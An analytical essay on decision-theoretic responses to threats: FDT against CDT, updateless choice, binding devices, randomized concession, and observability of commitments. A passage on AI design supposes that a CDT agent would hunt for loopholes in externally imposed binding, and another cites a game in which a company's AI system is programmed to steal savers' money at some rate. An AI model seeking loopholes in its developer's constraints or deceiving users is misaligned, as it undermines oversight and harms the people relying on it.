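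A frozen account fixes the probability of payment at zero for every demand, while a reasoning agent can set it at 33 percent for one letter and 9 percent for another. Compared with the court order, updateless Bob therefore saves up to $3,000, on average, on each letter that gets through, in addition to the $200 in fees.

### Guessing Alice's payoffs

To set his odds of conceding, Bob needs to know how much Alice would lose by pressing the button. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in. A target with partial information should concede only with a probability low enough that he is sure it doesn't make the threat worthwhile.

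Suppose Bob knows only that pressing the button would cost Alice between $100 and $500. To be safe he must assume $100, so he can pay at most one time in eleven. His expected loss from a stray letter is then about $9,200, which removes most of the saving from sometimes paying.

Alice also has a reason to mislead Bob about how much the button costs her. If he thinks it costs her $5,000 when it really costs $500, he will pay up to five times in six, and she can expect to gain about $750 by threatening him. Once she has wired up the button, she wants him to overestimate her cost, whereas a threatener ordinarily wants her threat to look cheap to carry out because that makes it more believable.

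### Convincing Alice of a number

Alice also has to believe that Bob pays with the probability his policy sets, and when that probability is close to the threshold, her estimate has to be very precise. The last column of the table covers the case where she can't tell Bob from his neighbors, some of whom always pay while the rest follow his policy. It gives the share of habitual payers above which she profits from threatening everyone.

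| Bob pays | Alice's expected loss from threatening | Bob's expected loss if threatened anyway | Habitual payers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $500 | $10,000 | 33% |
| 20% of the time | $200 | $8,200 | 17% |
| 30% of the time | $50 | $7,300 | 5% |
| 33% of the time | $5 | $7,030 | 0.5% |

If the chance of paying is 33 percent, one habitual payer in 200 is enough to bring letters to the whole street. Bob would be wise to stay well below his limit, but each percentage point by which he lowers his chance of paying adds $90 to his expected loss when a letter comes. Moving from flat refusal to 33 percent cuts that loss by about 30 percent, so it helps him only if letters come less than about 1.4 times as often as they would under flat refusal, and the increase could easily be larger than that.

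Alice can't reliably infer from Bob's record how often he gives in. If he has received ten threats and paid three times, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. She would need to see more than 2,000 cases to estimate it to within two percentage points, and a policy that works produces hardly any cases. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines this kind of problem in games where one player commits to a probability and the other sees only a limited number of past moves. In some of its examples, the committed player does better than if the other player could see the probability exactly, and in others the advantage of committing disappears. A frozen account is much easier to check, because Alice only has to look at the register once.

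She might also gamble on getting a concession. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using such odds in real life, objects that the odds give an overoptimistic opponent an excuse to make a low offer, which a flat refusal does not.

Bob also has to draw once and stick to the result. If he makes a fresh draw for every letter, Alice can write twice before the deadline. The chance that he pays at least once then rises to 55 percent, and she expects to gain about $327. But refusing all later offers is awkward in ordinary bargaining, because people sometimes have honest reasons to come back with a better one. Samin points out that a responder who turns down later unfair offers but accepts fair ones can still be exploited. A proposer can ask for $9 of the $10, succeed half the time, and otherwise fall back on an even split, for an average of $7. He recommends bargaining until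 the other side has made its best offer, and only then deciding at random whether to accept.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

The rule requires a fair outcome to measure from, and in his 2013 post Yudkowsky assumes one, which he calls "magical". In the ultimatum game, an equal split is an obvious candidate. In less symmetrical cases, Samin suggests that people might use their own sense of fairness or the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains by each party's contribution. According to the Arbital page, nobody has derived the solution from scratch in any plausible formal system. The solution is therefore a proposal for how agents of this kind might behave, and it doesn't follow from FDT or updatelessness alone.

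If the proposer sincerely thinks $6 is her fair share and the responder disagrees, the rule still lets them make a deal about five times in six, but they lose the whole $10 the rest of the time. Yudkowsky deliberately accepts some waste of this kind. He was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste entirely and give nobody a reason to lie about what they want.

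With Alice's button, the price is far higher. Suppose she sincerely believes that Bob owes her the $1,000, and she is willing to take a small loss to discourage other debtors. Bob believes he owes her nothing, so he pays only a third of the time. In the other two thirds, the button destroys $10,500 between them. Two people acting in good faith would destroy $7,000 on average over a $1,000 debt. Bob's rule keeps a selfish Alice away, but it gives him little protection against someone who thinks she is in the right. (Critics also ask why Alice couldn't commit first to ignoring his odds, or be a threatener who never responds to them.)

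### Using a lottery device

An external device could follow the same policy. For example, Bob's bank could hold his money under a published instruction. When a demand for $1,000 arrives, the bank draws a random number, pays with a probability of 33 percent, and otherwise freezes the account until the deadline passes. This gives Bob the same odds of paying as reasoning would and stops Alice from asking twice.

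The bank must not reveal the draw before Alice decides whether to write. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that committing to a probability differs from choosing at random which fixed commitment to make, because in the second case the other player sees the result before acting. If the bank drew in January and published the result, Alice would write only in the years when the account was open, and Bob would pay her every time.

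A device also has an advantage over a private die roll, because the other party doesn't have to trust the person rolling. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author told their boss that they would certainly stay in their job after the best performance rating, would stay with a probability of 90 percent after an average one, and with lower probabilities after worse ones. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll and turned down an offer of cryptographic proof. Alice has less reason to trust Bob. Once the button is wired up, he would save $9,000 by paying whatever the die showed, and if she suspects that he would do so, his stated 33 percent chance of paying will look like 100 percent to her.

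A more basic difficulty is that language models can't reliably follow the odds without help. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When they reasoned before answering, they almost never chose a letter they were supposed to pick a third of the time, and they always chose one they were supposed to pick nine times in ten. If a model like this were told to pay 33 percent of the time, it would nearly always refuse, which deters Alice but saves nothing when she writes anyway. If it were told to swerve 97 percent of the time, it would probably always swerve, and a driver who knew this could collect 5 points every time by going straight.

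Better reasoning about the odds doesn't fix this. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) gave five models a gene-matching problem in which the best policy was to answer "A" 40 percent of the time. All five worked this out but then almost never answered "A". Showing models their earlier choices didn't make them random either. In Foster's test with a target of one third, one model chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences, when chance would produce about 12. A threatener who could see the record could count the concessions and wait until one was due.

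A random-number tool largely solved the problem of following stated odds, cutting the models' average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But when Foster let the models choose their own strategy in a game, some stopped using the tool. One drew a number in only 7 percent of its decisions after one of the prizes was raised. Such a model might skip the draw, so it would be safer to have the bank make it.

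The bank's instruction can set the odds of payment with the formula c/(c + d), and the letter supplies d, but somebody still has to estimate c for each new threatener. If Bob estimates it after the letter arrives, CDT Bob will choose a value high enough to make payment almost certain, and Alice can foresee that. If he fixes the value beforehand, the device is secure but can't adjust to a threatener he didn't expect.

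## The case that refusal must be secured from outside

Schwarz agrees that people with a reputation for refusing threats receive fewer of them, but he denies that this gives anyone a reason to refuse a threat that has already arrived. On this view, if Bob wants to refuse Alice's threat, he has to arrange it before she writes, because once he has her letter, paying is the better choice.

### Donald and Stormy

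In Schwarz's example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is thinking of blackmailing him. If Donald refused and exposed her as a blackmailer, his own secret would come out and both of them would suffer. Paying her hush money would hurt him less. Stormy can work this out, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that Donald would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists usually conclude that Donald would be better off irrational, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing is rational.

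Schwarz calls their advice insane and illustrates why with a case like omnizoid's, but starker. A man can buy a blackmailer's silence about a ruinous secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but sometimes errs, so even a man who always refuses can be blackmailed. The man also knows that he will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. According to FDT he should refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who refuse. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" and the man must choose between losing $1 and losing everything.

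Bob is in the same position once he has read Alice's letter. Schwarz points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act entirely by situations in which nobody performs it. FDT favors refusing because of the cases in which no letter arrives, and in those cases Bob has nothing to refuse. Schwarz sees no reason to choose an act on that basis.

### Two ways of keeping score

Suppose Alice can send threatening letters to 2,000 people who each own $10,000. Half would pay and half would refuse. She recognizes every payer but mistakes one refuser in 100 for a payer. All 1,000 payers get letters and end up with $9,000 each. Ten refusers get letters and lose everything, while the other 990 keep all their money.

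| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | $9,000 | $9,900 |
| Average over those who get a letter | $9,000 | $0 |

FDT's defenders point to the first row. Schwarz accepts that this row shows which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent meant to do as well as possible over its lifetime. But he thinks that which act is rational is a separate question, and he uses the second row to answer it.

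A commenter on his post, artifax, replies that the $0 outcome can't happen if Alice never makes mistakes and is rare if she makes few, so refusers do better either way. Schwarz answers that he meant fallible predictors. He would judge a decision theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but he admits that he can't prove this is the better test. Another defender, dxu, argues, much as Soares does, that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real. He thinks he sees dxu's point but finds no argument that it matters to rational choice.

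Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which row is better, because neither has an argument that the other would have to accept.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse over their whole lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and is happier. This objection applies to the logical half of FDT, since it depends on treating the father's past decision as if the son's reasoning settled it. An updateless agent with an ordinary notion of causation would not have the children, so the objection barely weakens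 the case for refusing Alice.

### A drug against threats

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known example of someone who gains by making himself irrational. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Opening the safe is also dangerous, because once the robber has the gold, he may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car.

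The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children, because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill a man who seems unable to write down his license plate number.

Parfit concludes that the man was rational to take the drug but that his actions under its influence are still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it to reject the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational.

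The drug works after the threat only because the robber can still change his mind. Once the man has taken it and cannot be persuaded, the robber gains nothing by shooting a child. Alice has already wired up the button, so if Bob took the drug on reading her letter, he would lose his $10,000. For the drug to work, he would have to take it before she committed herself, and she would have to know that he had.

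Parfit returned to the subject in a dispute with the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. (Schwarz faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for not discussing Gauthier, whose view is close to theirs.) Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to make the other his slave. The other frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

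Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that people need not keep a disposition that has turned out to make their lives worse. Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and the disposition has therefore benefited him on balance. A rescue party has also just landed, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it still seems rational for the man to refuse and die, which Parfit finds absurd.

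An FDT agent on the island has the same problem, because it would also refuse if its earlier beliefs made refusing the best policy. But it avoids another of Parfit's objections. In the robbery, the drugged man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning achieves nothing if the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational because it comes from a useful disposition. An agent choosing a whole policy would keep the safe shut and leave the manuscripts alone.

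Parfit observes that his side and Gauthier's agree that people should acquire the useful disposition if they can, and disagree only about whether it is rational to act on it. He also reports an objection from Shelly Kagan that applies equally to the argument that CDT must be wrong because CDT agents would want to stop following it. If CDT is true, its rivals are false, however useful it would be to believe them, and if CDT is false, its advice to adopt a rival is no evidence for that rival. A defender of FDT can reply that a theory has already failed if it advises people to abandon it, but Parfit's robbery example is meant to show that a perfectly good theory can give this advice.

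### The ability to bind oneself

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a rational agent who ends up badly off only because she can't bind herself. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about the apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece gives her a little more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If she believes that her present choice won't affect her later ones, she takes every piece and has to leave the Garden.

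If Eve could bind herself, she might take a million pieces and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, conclude that she has reasoned correctly and suffers only because she cannot bind herself. CDT Bob can defend himself the same way when he pays Alice.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity for binding. He notes that game theory is full of rational agents who do badly because they can't make credible threats or assurances. By binding he means that a person turns his later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. A bound Bob refuses when the letter arrives, but he no longer has a decision to make. Schwarz can therefore accept that rational agents sometimes end up refusing while denying that refusing is ever the rational choice in a case like Bob's.

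Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding. An agent might have an extra option, such as a court order, that leads directly to the outcome of a plan, or it might have the willpower to stick to a plan. Willpower is useless to an agent that always follows CDT, because it would have followed a plan that agrees with CDT anyway and will drop one that conflicts with CDT when the time comes. So CDT Bob can't refuse by being resolute. He needs something that changes his later options or their value to him.

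Meacham doesn't think this excuses CDT. If an agent comes to grief for lack of a binding device, he argues, pointing out that it would have been fine with one is like pointing out that it would have been fine in some other situation. The excuse would work if every decision rule failed without such a device, but he describes one that doesn't, which he calls cohesive decision theory. Let CS be a comprehensive strategy, which fixes an act for every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

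CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be. Here iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w, and ic(w : CS) is how probable it initially thought w would be if it followed the strategy. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does whatever that strategy prescribes now. In other words, it does what it would have bound itself to do. This is updateless choice, reached through the literature on binding.

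The rule has odd results of its own, as Meacham admits. An alcoholic might enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober but expect to start drinking if she went. Under the rule she should go, because going and not drinking is the best strategy and the rule ranks strategies as if she were certain to carry them out.

### CDT agents that bind themselves

A CDT agent can also refuse threats if it has the right desires. Schwarz says that if Donald were proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him, refusing would be rational even by CDT. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to other people. He also notes that a CDT agent with a vengeful streak rarely gets into situations like Donald's. An engineer is free to choose an agent's desires in this way, though it's fair to object that giving Donald new desires replaces his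 problem without solving it.

Suppose Bob is vengeful, and each dollar in Alice's hands bothers him as much as losing w dollars of his own. Paying is then worth 9,000 − 11,000w to him and refusing is worth −9,500w, so he refuses only if w is greater than 6. Someone that vengeful would spend $6 to make Alice lose $1, and would turn down most ordinary trades with her. It would be safer for Bob to have a narrower kind of pride, such as a dislike of giving in to threats that outweighs a loss of $9,000. But even that fails if Alice can threaten something more valuable, like his house. It would also make him refuse a threatener who writes to everyone, whether or not they are likely to pay, and an updateless Bob would pay that threatener.

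Another worry is that an agent that sets its own policy could drop it once the threat arrives. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, suggests an agent that can lower the value it places on an outcome but never raise it. He compares this to making a promise, which makes breaking one's word worse without making keeping it better, and to building a robot that will zap its owner for giving in.

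Suppose Bob lowers the value of paying by the equivalent of $10,000. Once he receives the letter, paying is worth −$1,000 to him and refusing is worth zero, so he refuses. He would like to restore the old value of paying, but he can't. He could still get himself to pay by lowering the value of refusing below −$1,000, but he has no reason to, because he would end up with −$1,000 instead of zero. If Alice can foresee this, she doesn't write the letter.

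In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that if CDT agents can commit in advance, doing well against exploitation is no evidence for updateless theories. An agent that makes such a commitment is following CDT, he argues, because making it has good causal consequences. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to some of CDT's rivals and says he had to be dragged into accepting this. In Bob's case, the argument seems right within limits. If binding were free and Alice could see it, CDT Bob and updateless Bob would both keep $10,000.

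A commenter objects that if CDT agents have to commit themselves to behaving like updateless agents, then updateless agents have won. DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent has reason to copy them only where other people can respond to its commitment. If an updateless agent and a CDT agent first hear of the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads, with no earlier chance to commit, the updateless agent hands over the $100 and the CDT agent keeps it. He compares the committed CDT agent to a person who follows strict rules because doing so has good results, and who still cares about results. A defender of updateless choice would want to count the cases in which the coin landed tails as well, which returns to the disagreement over how to evaluate choices.

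### Does the agent have to see the threat coming?

Updateless agents still seem to have the advantage of not needing to foresee the threat. A freeze on Bob's bank account does nothing if Alice demands his car, so CDT Bob has to think of the car beforehand. Updateless Bob can read the letter first and then work out which policy was best according to his earlier beliefs. Meacham says his own rule requires no foresight, plans or willpower.

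DiGiovanni answers a similar claim about agents that want to cooperate, and his answer also applies to threats. If the agent was updateless before the letter came, it had already committed itself to a way of choosing, much as a CDT agent can. If it became updateless only on reading the letter, there is no reason to think Alice's forecast accounted for the change. He adds that deciding updatelessly goes against a strong default, because an agent normally uses everything it knows. He also notes that the agent still has to work out after the fact what would have been best beforehand.

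This shows that an updateless agent also needs to be prepared, either by itself or by its developer, but a single preparation covers the car, the house and anything else Alice thinks of. To match this, CDT Bob needs an equally general commitment, for example to refuse any threat that he would have wanted to be bound to refuse. He doesn't have to foresee each threat, but he must realize that threats of some kind may come and commit himself before anyone assesses how he would respond.

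Sometimes an agent cannot commit early enough to influence a prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail has the same structure, and only an agent with FDT's logical notion of causation refuses the blackmail.

A general commitment also has to be worth making before the agent knows which situations it will face. Schwarz shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take a closed box alone or together with a clear box holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the player to leave the clear one. If predictors are accurate, people who have bound themselves to take one box get $1,000,000, and those who take both get $1,000. In Schwarz's sequel, Newcomb's Revenge, the million goes to people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone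 takes both boxes in the sequel, so those who had bound themselves to take one box in the original get $1,000, and those who hadn't get $1,001,000. The commitment gains $999,000 in the original and loses $1,000,000 in the sequel, so it pays only if the original is at least slightly more likely to come up.

A commenter replies that situations like the original are common, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz suspects that many everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if one ignores how much people care about integrity and reputation. With threats, refusers seem to do better on balance. People like Alice exist, and it is hard to think of anyone who pays people for being easy to extort, although some threateners harm refusers without checking who they are. An updateless agent faces the same uncertainty in its prior beliefs.

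### Commitment under another name

Schwarz describes a route from binding to FDT. Suppose someone has bound himself to act blindly, in every situation, as agents who do well in that situation would act. He might as well do so deliberately, by asking each time what such agents are disposed to do, and he would then be following something very like FDT. So perhaps updateless theories are theories about what to commit oneself to, not rivals to CDT about which act is rational.

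On this reading, much of the dispute looks verbal. Schwarz, Parfit and FDT's defenders can all agree that being a refuser is an advantage when threateners can tell, and that someone who gets a letter anyway would end up richer by paying. They disagree about whether to call his refusal rational, which makes no difference to Alice.

Some differences remain for someone designing an AI agent, whatever one calls them. The table compares three versions of Bob, assuming that he always values what Alice threatens more than what she demands.

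| Alice's approach | CDT Bob, able to freeze his account | CDT Bob, able to make a general commitment | FDT Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on Bob now and would demand money | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Checks on Bob now and would demand his car | Gives it up | Refuses | Refuses |
| Relies on a forecast made before Bob could commit | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The designs also differ in whether the agent wants to stay bound. If a letter gets through to CDT Bob while his account is frozen, he would pay up to $9,000 to anyone who could lift the freeze before midnight, whereas Updateless Bob would leave it in place. This difference could matter a great deal for a capable AI agent, because a developer who relied on external binding alone would have to expect a CDT agent to look for loopholes as soon as a threat arrived. A threatener who expected the same might send a threat in the hope that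 the agent would find one. An automaton of the kind Schwarz describes wouldn't look for loopholes, but an agent bound only by a court order still could.

Parfit discusses Gauthier's claim that people can't intend to do something they believe would be irrational. He thinks this is too strong, since drugs or hypnosis might make it possible, but he allows that believing the act rational could make the intention much easier to form, because a person might then simply decide to do it. So it could be useful to believe an updateless theory even if it were false. But Parfit thinks people can't easily adopt a belief just because it would benefit them. A developer may be able to avoid this problem by training an agent to reason updatelessly from the start.

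## Whether threateners can tell how the agent decides

An agent that would refuse every threat gains nothing from that policy if threateners mistake it for one that would pay. Let a be Alice's detection accuracy, the probability that she correctly judges whether a target would pay or refuse. She threatens every target she thinks would pay and no others.

### How accurate Alice has to be

Let h be the harm Alice threatens and d her demand. If Bob would refuse, she writes to him only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, and he loses h. If he would pay, she recognizes this with probability a, and he loses d. Refusing costs him less on average when (1 − a)h < ad, which means

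a > h/(h + d).

With a harm of $10,000 and a demand of $1,000, the accuracy threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, refusing costs Bob $500 on average and paying costs him $950. At 80 percent, refusing costs $2,000 on average and paying costs $800. The same updateless reasoning therefore leads Bob to refuse if he thinks Alice is 95 percent accurate and to pay if he thinks she is 80 percent accurate.

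Small demands are harder to refuse. If Alice demanded $100, refusing would make sense for Bob only if she were right about him at least 99 percent of the time, but if she demanded $5,000, two times in three would be enough. For omnizoid's $1 demand, backed by a harm worth $1,000,000, refusing makes sense only if the blackmailer errs no more than about once in a million cases. A threatener can exploit this by asking for less. If Alice and Bob both know that her accuracy is 80 percent, she can demand just under $2,500, the most an updateless Bob would pay.

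The two kinds of mistake may not be equally common. In general, Bob should refuse if a refuser's chance of getting a letter is less than d/h times a payer's chance, where d/h is a tenth in his case. If Alice wrote to only 20 percent of payers and 1 percent of refusers, refusing would cost Bob $100 on average and paying would cost him $200. Bob should still refuse even though Alice would miss most payers, because she would so rarely write to a refuser.

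### When few people refuse

So far, Alice has spared everyone who looks like a refuser. Whether that is in her interest depends on how many refusers there are.

Suppose Alice's accuracy is 80 percent and 100 people in 1,000 would refuse. Eighty of these refusers look like refusers to her, but so do 180 of the 900 payers. Of the 260 people who look like refusers, 69 percent would pay. Alice needs only one in three to pay to break even, so she writes to them too and gains about $540 from each on average. If 500 people in 1,000 would refuse, then 400 refusers and 100 payers look like refusers. Only 20 percent of them would pay, and writing to them would lose her $200 each on average, so she doesn't.

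If r is the share of refusers and c is what carrying out the threat costs Alice, she spares people who look like refusers only when

a > (1 − r)d / ((1 − r)d + rc).

Bob should refuse only if her accuracy passes both this threshold and his own 91 percent.

| Share of refusers | Accuracy needed for Alice to spare apparent refusers | Accuracy needed for Bob to do better by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
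| 10% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% |

When fewer than one target in six refuses, Alice's threshold is the higher one, so the first people to adopt a policy of refusing run the greatest risk. When nearly all targets refuse, payers can benefit from the others' refusal. If Alice's accuracy is 80 percent and more than eight targets in nine refuse, she writes to nobody, because most of the people who look like payers are refusers she has misjudged.

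FDT's logical notion of causation can change whether an agent pays. Suppose nine targets in ten are copies of one AI model. At 80 percent accuracy, a copy that follows FDT would refuse, because it chooses as if it were choosing for all the copies, and Alice writes to nobody if they all refuse. An updateless copy with an ordinary notion of causation would pay if it expected the others to pay.

The same arithmetic applies to external binding. If one person in ten has a frozen account and bank records are confidential, Alice writes to everyone, and the people with frozen accounts lose everything. Even with a public register, Alice might see that Bob's account is frozen without knowing whether he keeps cash at home. If more than a third of people with frozen accounts could pay some other way, she does better to threaten them all.

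### Commitments seen through noise

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other party observes the commitment with even slight noise.

Bob's $200 court order illustrates the argument. Suppose the public register is right 99 percent of the time and Alice is certain that Bob has bought the order. If the register lists his account as open, she assumes a clerical error and doesn't threaten him. Bob would then be just as safe without the order, so he saves the $200, and Alice can no longer be certain that he bought the order. Unless people randomize, the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone) is that nobody buys the order and Alice threatens everyone.

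The result depends on ruling out randomization. Van Damme and Hurkens replied to it in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) by showing that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with some randomizing that comes close to full commitment when the noise is small. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, worked through Bagwell's example by computer. The first mover gets 4 points without commitment and 5 with perfectly visible commitment. If the signal is right 99 percent of the time, then in one equilibrium the first mover commits 99 percent of the time and gets about 4.99 points. Such equilibria exist as long as the signal is right at least three times in four. But the equilibrium without commitment also remains, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which one people will reach.

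Bob's case has a similar equilibrium. About 99.5 percent of people buy the order, and Alice writes to roughly 22 percent of those whose accounts the register lists as open. Everyone expects to lose about $222, compared with $1,000 if nobody could commit. For a device that costs k, the register's accuracy must exceed (h + k)/(h + d), which is 92.7 percent here. An updateless Bob needs slightly less accuracy because he pays no fee.

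Later work also suggests that a little noise rarely destroys commitment. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that small noise always approximately preserves at least one of the noise-free outcomes in games with any number of players, barring special coincidences in the payoffs. In the experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality, and the behavior of experienced players did not support his prediction.

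A related problem arises if observing a commitment has a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe the commitment. It also finds that the commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational. If Alice is sure what the register says, she won't pay to consult it, and Bob then doesn't need to buy the order.

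Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, answer that people are almost never this certain about one another. As long as Alice has some doubt about what Bob has done, and his action affects what she should do, she will pay something to find out, so his commitment can still work.

The amount Alice will pay to identify refusers depends on how common they are. If half of her targets refuse, threatening everyone earns her $250 per person and threatening only payers earns her $500, so perfect information is worth $250 per person. It is worth $50 if 10 percent refuse and $5 if 1 percent refuse. When refusers are rare, Alice won't make much effort to identify them.

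An updateless refusal is less vulnerable to Bagwell's argument than a court order, because refusing costs nothing until a letter comes. If Alice is certain that Bob will refuse, and so never writes to him, he would save nothing by switching to paying. But if some letters arrive whatever he does, refusing costs him an extra $9,000 each time. If 2.2 percent of people get such a letter, a policy of refusing costs about $200 on average, the same as the court order, and the argument applies again.

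### Delegates with secret instructions

The value of a delegate who has no authority to pay also depends on what outsiders can see. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) found that in games where everyone knows the delegates' contracts, suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome (one where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off) the only equilibrium of its kind.

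Much of this power disappears if outsiders can't see the contracts. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) report a 1991 result by Katz that delegation through unobservable contracts doesn't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. They point out that such contracts could still matter, because some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would otherwise carry out, and delegation might make those threats credible.

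Bob's situation has such an equilibrium. If Bob would refuse to pay and Alice doesn't write, neither gains by changing strategy alone. But CDT Bob would pay if a letter came, so Alice has no reason to believe he would refuse. Delegation could help by making an existing equilibrium believable, even if it creates no new one.

Koçkesen and Ok show how this could happen when outsiders can see that someone has hired a delegate but not on what terms. In their example, a proposer can offer a responder $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. A responder who plays for herself accepts the $1. She could instead hire an agent under a tough contract, which rewards rejecting the low offer, or a weak one, which rewards accepting any offer. Either contract costs her money, and the weak one gets her nothing she couldn't get without an agent. So if hiring an agent costs less than the $4 she stands to gain,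 a proposer who meets one can infer that the contract is tough and offer $5.

By the same reasoning, Alice might infer that Bob would not have paid a lawyer to control his money unless the lawyer had orders to refuse. The inference is weaker outside the example because people hire lawyers for many reasons. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody can renegotiate the contract later, but a real client might quietly phone the lawyer to change the orders when the letter arrives. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations where unseen delegation helps. How much it helps depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions, whether the encounter might be repeated, and how likely outsiders are to find out.

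### Reading or running the other agent

An agent's source code could in principle reveal far more about how it decides than a contract does. In a program game, each party submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither party would gain by replacing only its own. Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. The simplest example is in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither owner gains by submitting a different program, since any change would make the other program defect.

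Tennenholtz also proved that a suitable pair of programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. These outcomes can favor Alice as well as Bob. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes survives however much the programs can see. Alice and Bob's game has two such equilibria, one in which she threatens and he pays, and one in which he would refuse and she doesn't write. Both remain if each can read the other, so transparency alone doesn't determine which one occurs.

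Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. If each party can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the possible outcomes without randomizing are exactly those of the original game. So information about Bob helps him only if it would look different if he were a payer. For example, Alice learns nothing useful from knowing which company built him if that company builds both payers and refusers.

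The ability to see how someone decides can also hurt the person who has it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines games in which only one party can simulate the other, at a cost. If someone pays the simulator enough that she always simulates, the simulated party in effect gets to commit first. In threat games, this removes the equilibrium that the simulator prefers. If Alice always checks Bob and then does whatever is best for her, he should refuse, and she ends up with $10,000 when she could have had $11,000. She might therefore prefer not to check, or to make sure that nothing she saw could change her mind.

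When simulation is costly, it can't remove all doubt. In the same paper, a saver can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system, which might steal it, or first pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system. In the equilibrium with simulation, she simulates five times in six, and the company programs the system to steal 7 percent of the time. If the system never stole, she would stop paying to simulate it. Lowering the price to $1,000 would reduce the theft rate to 1 percent, but she would still simulate five times in six.

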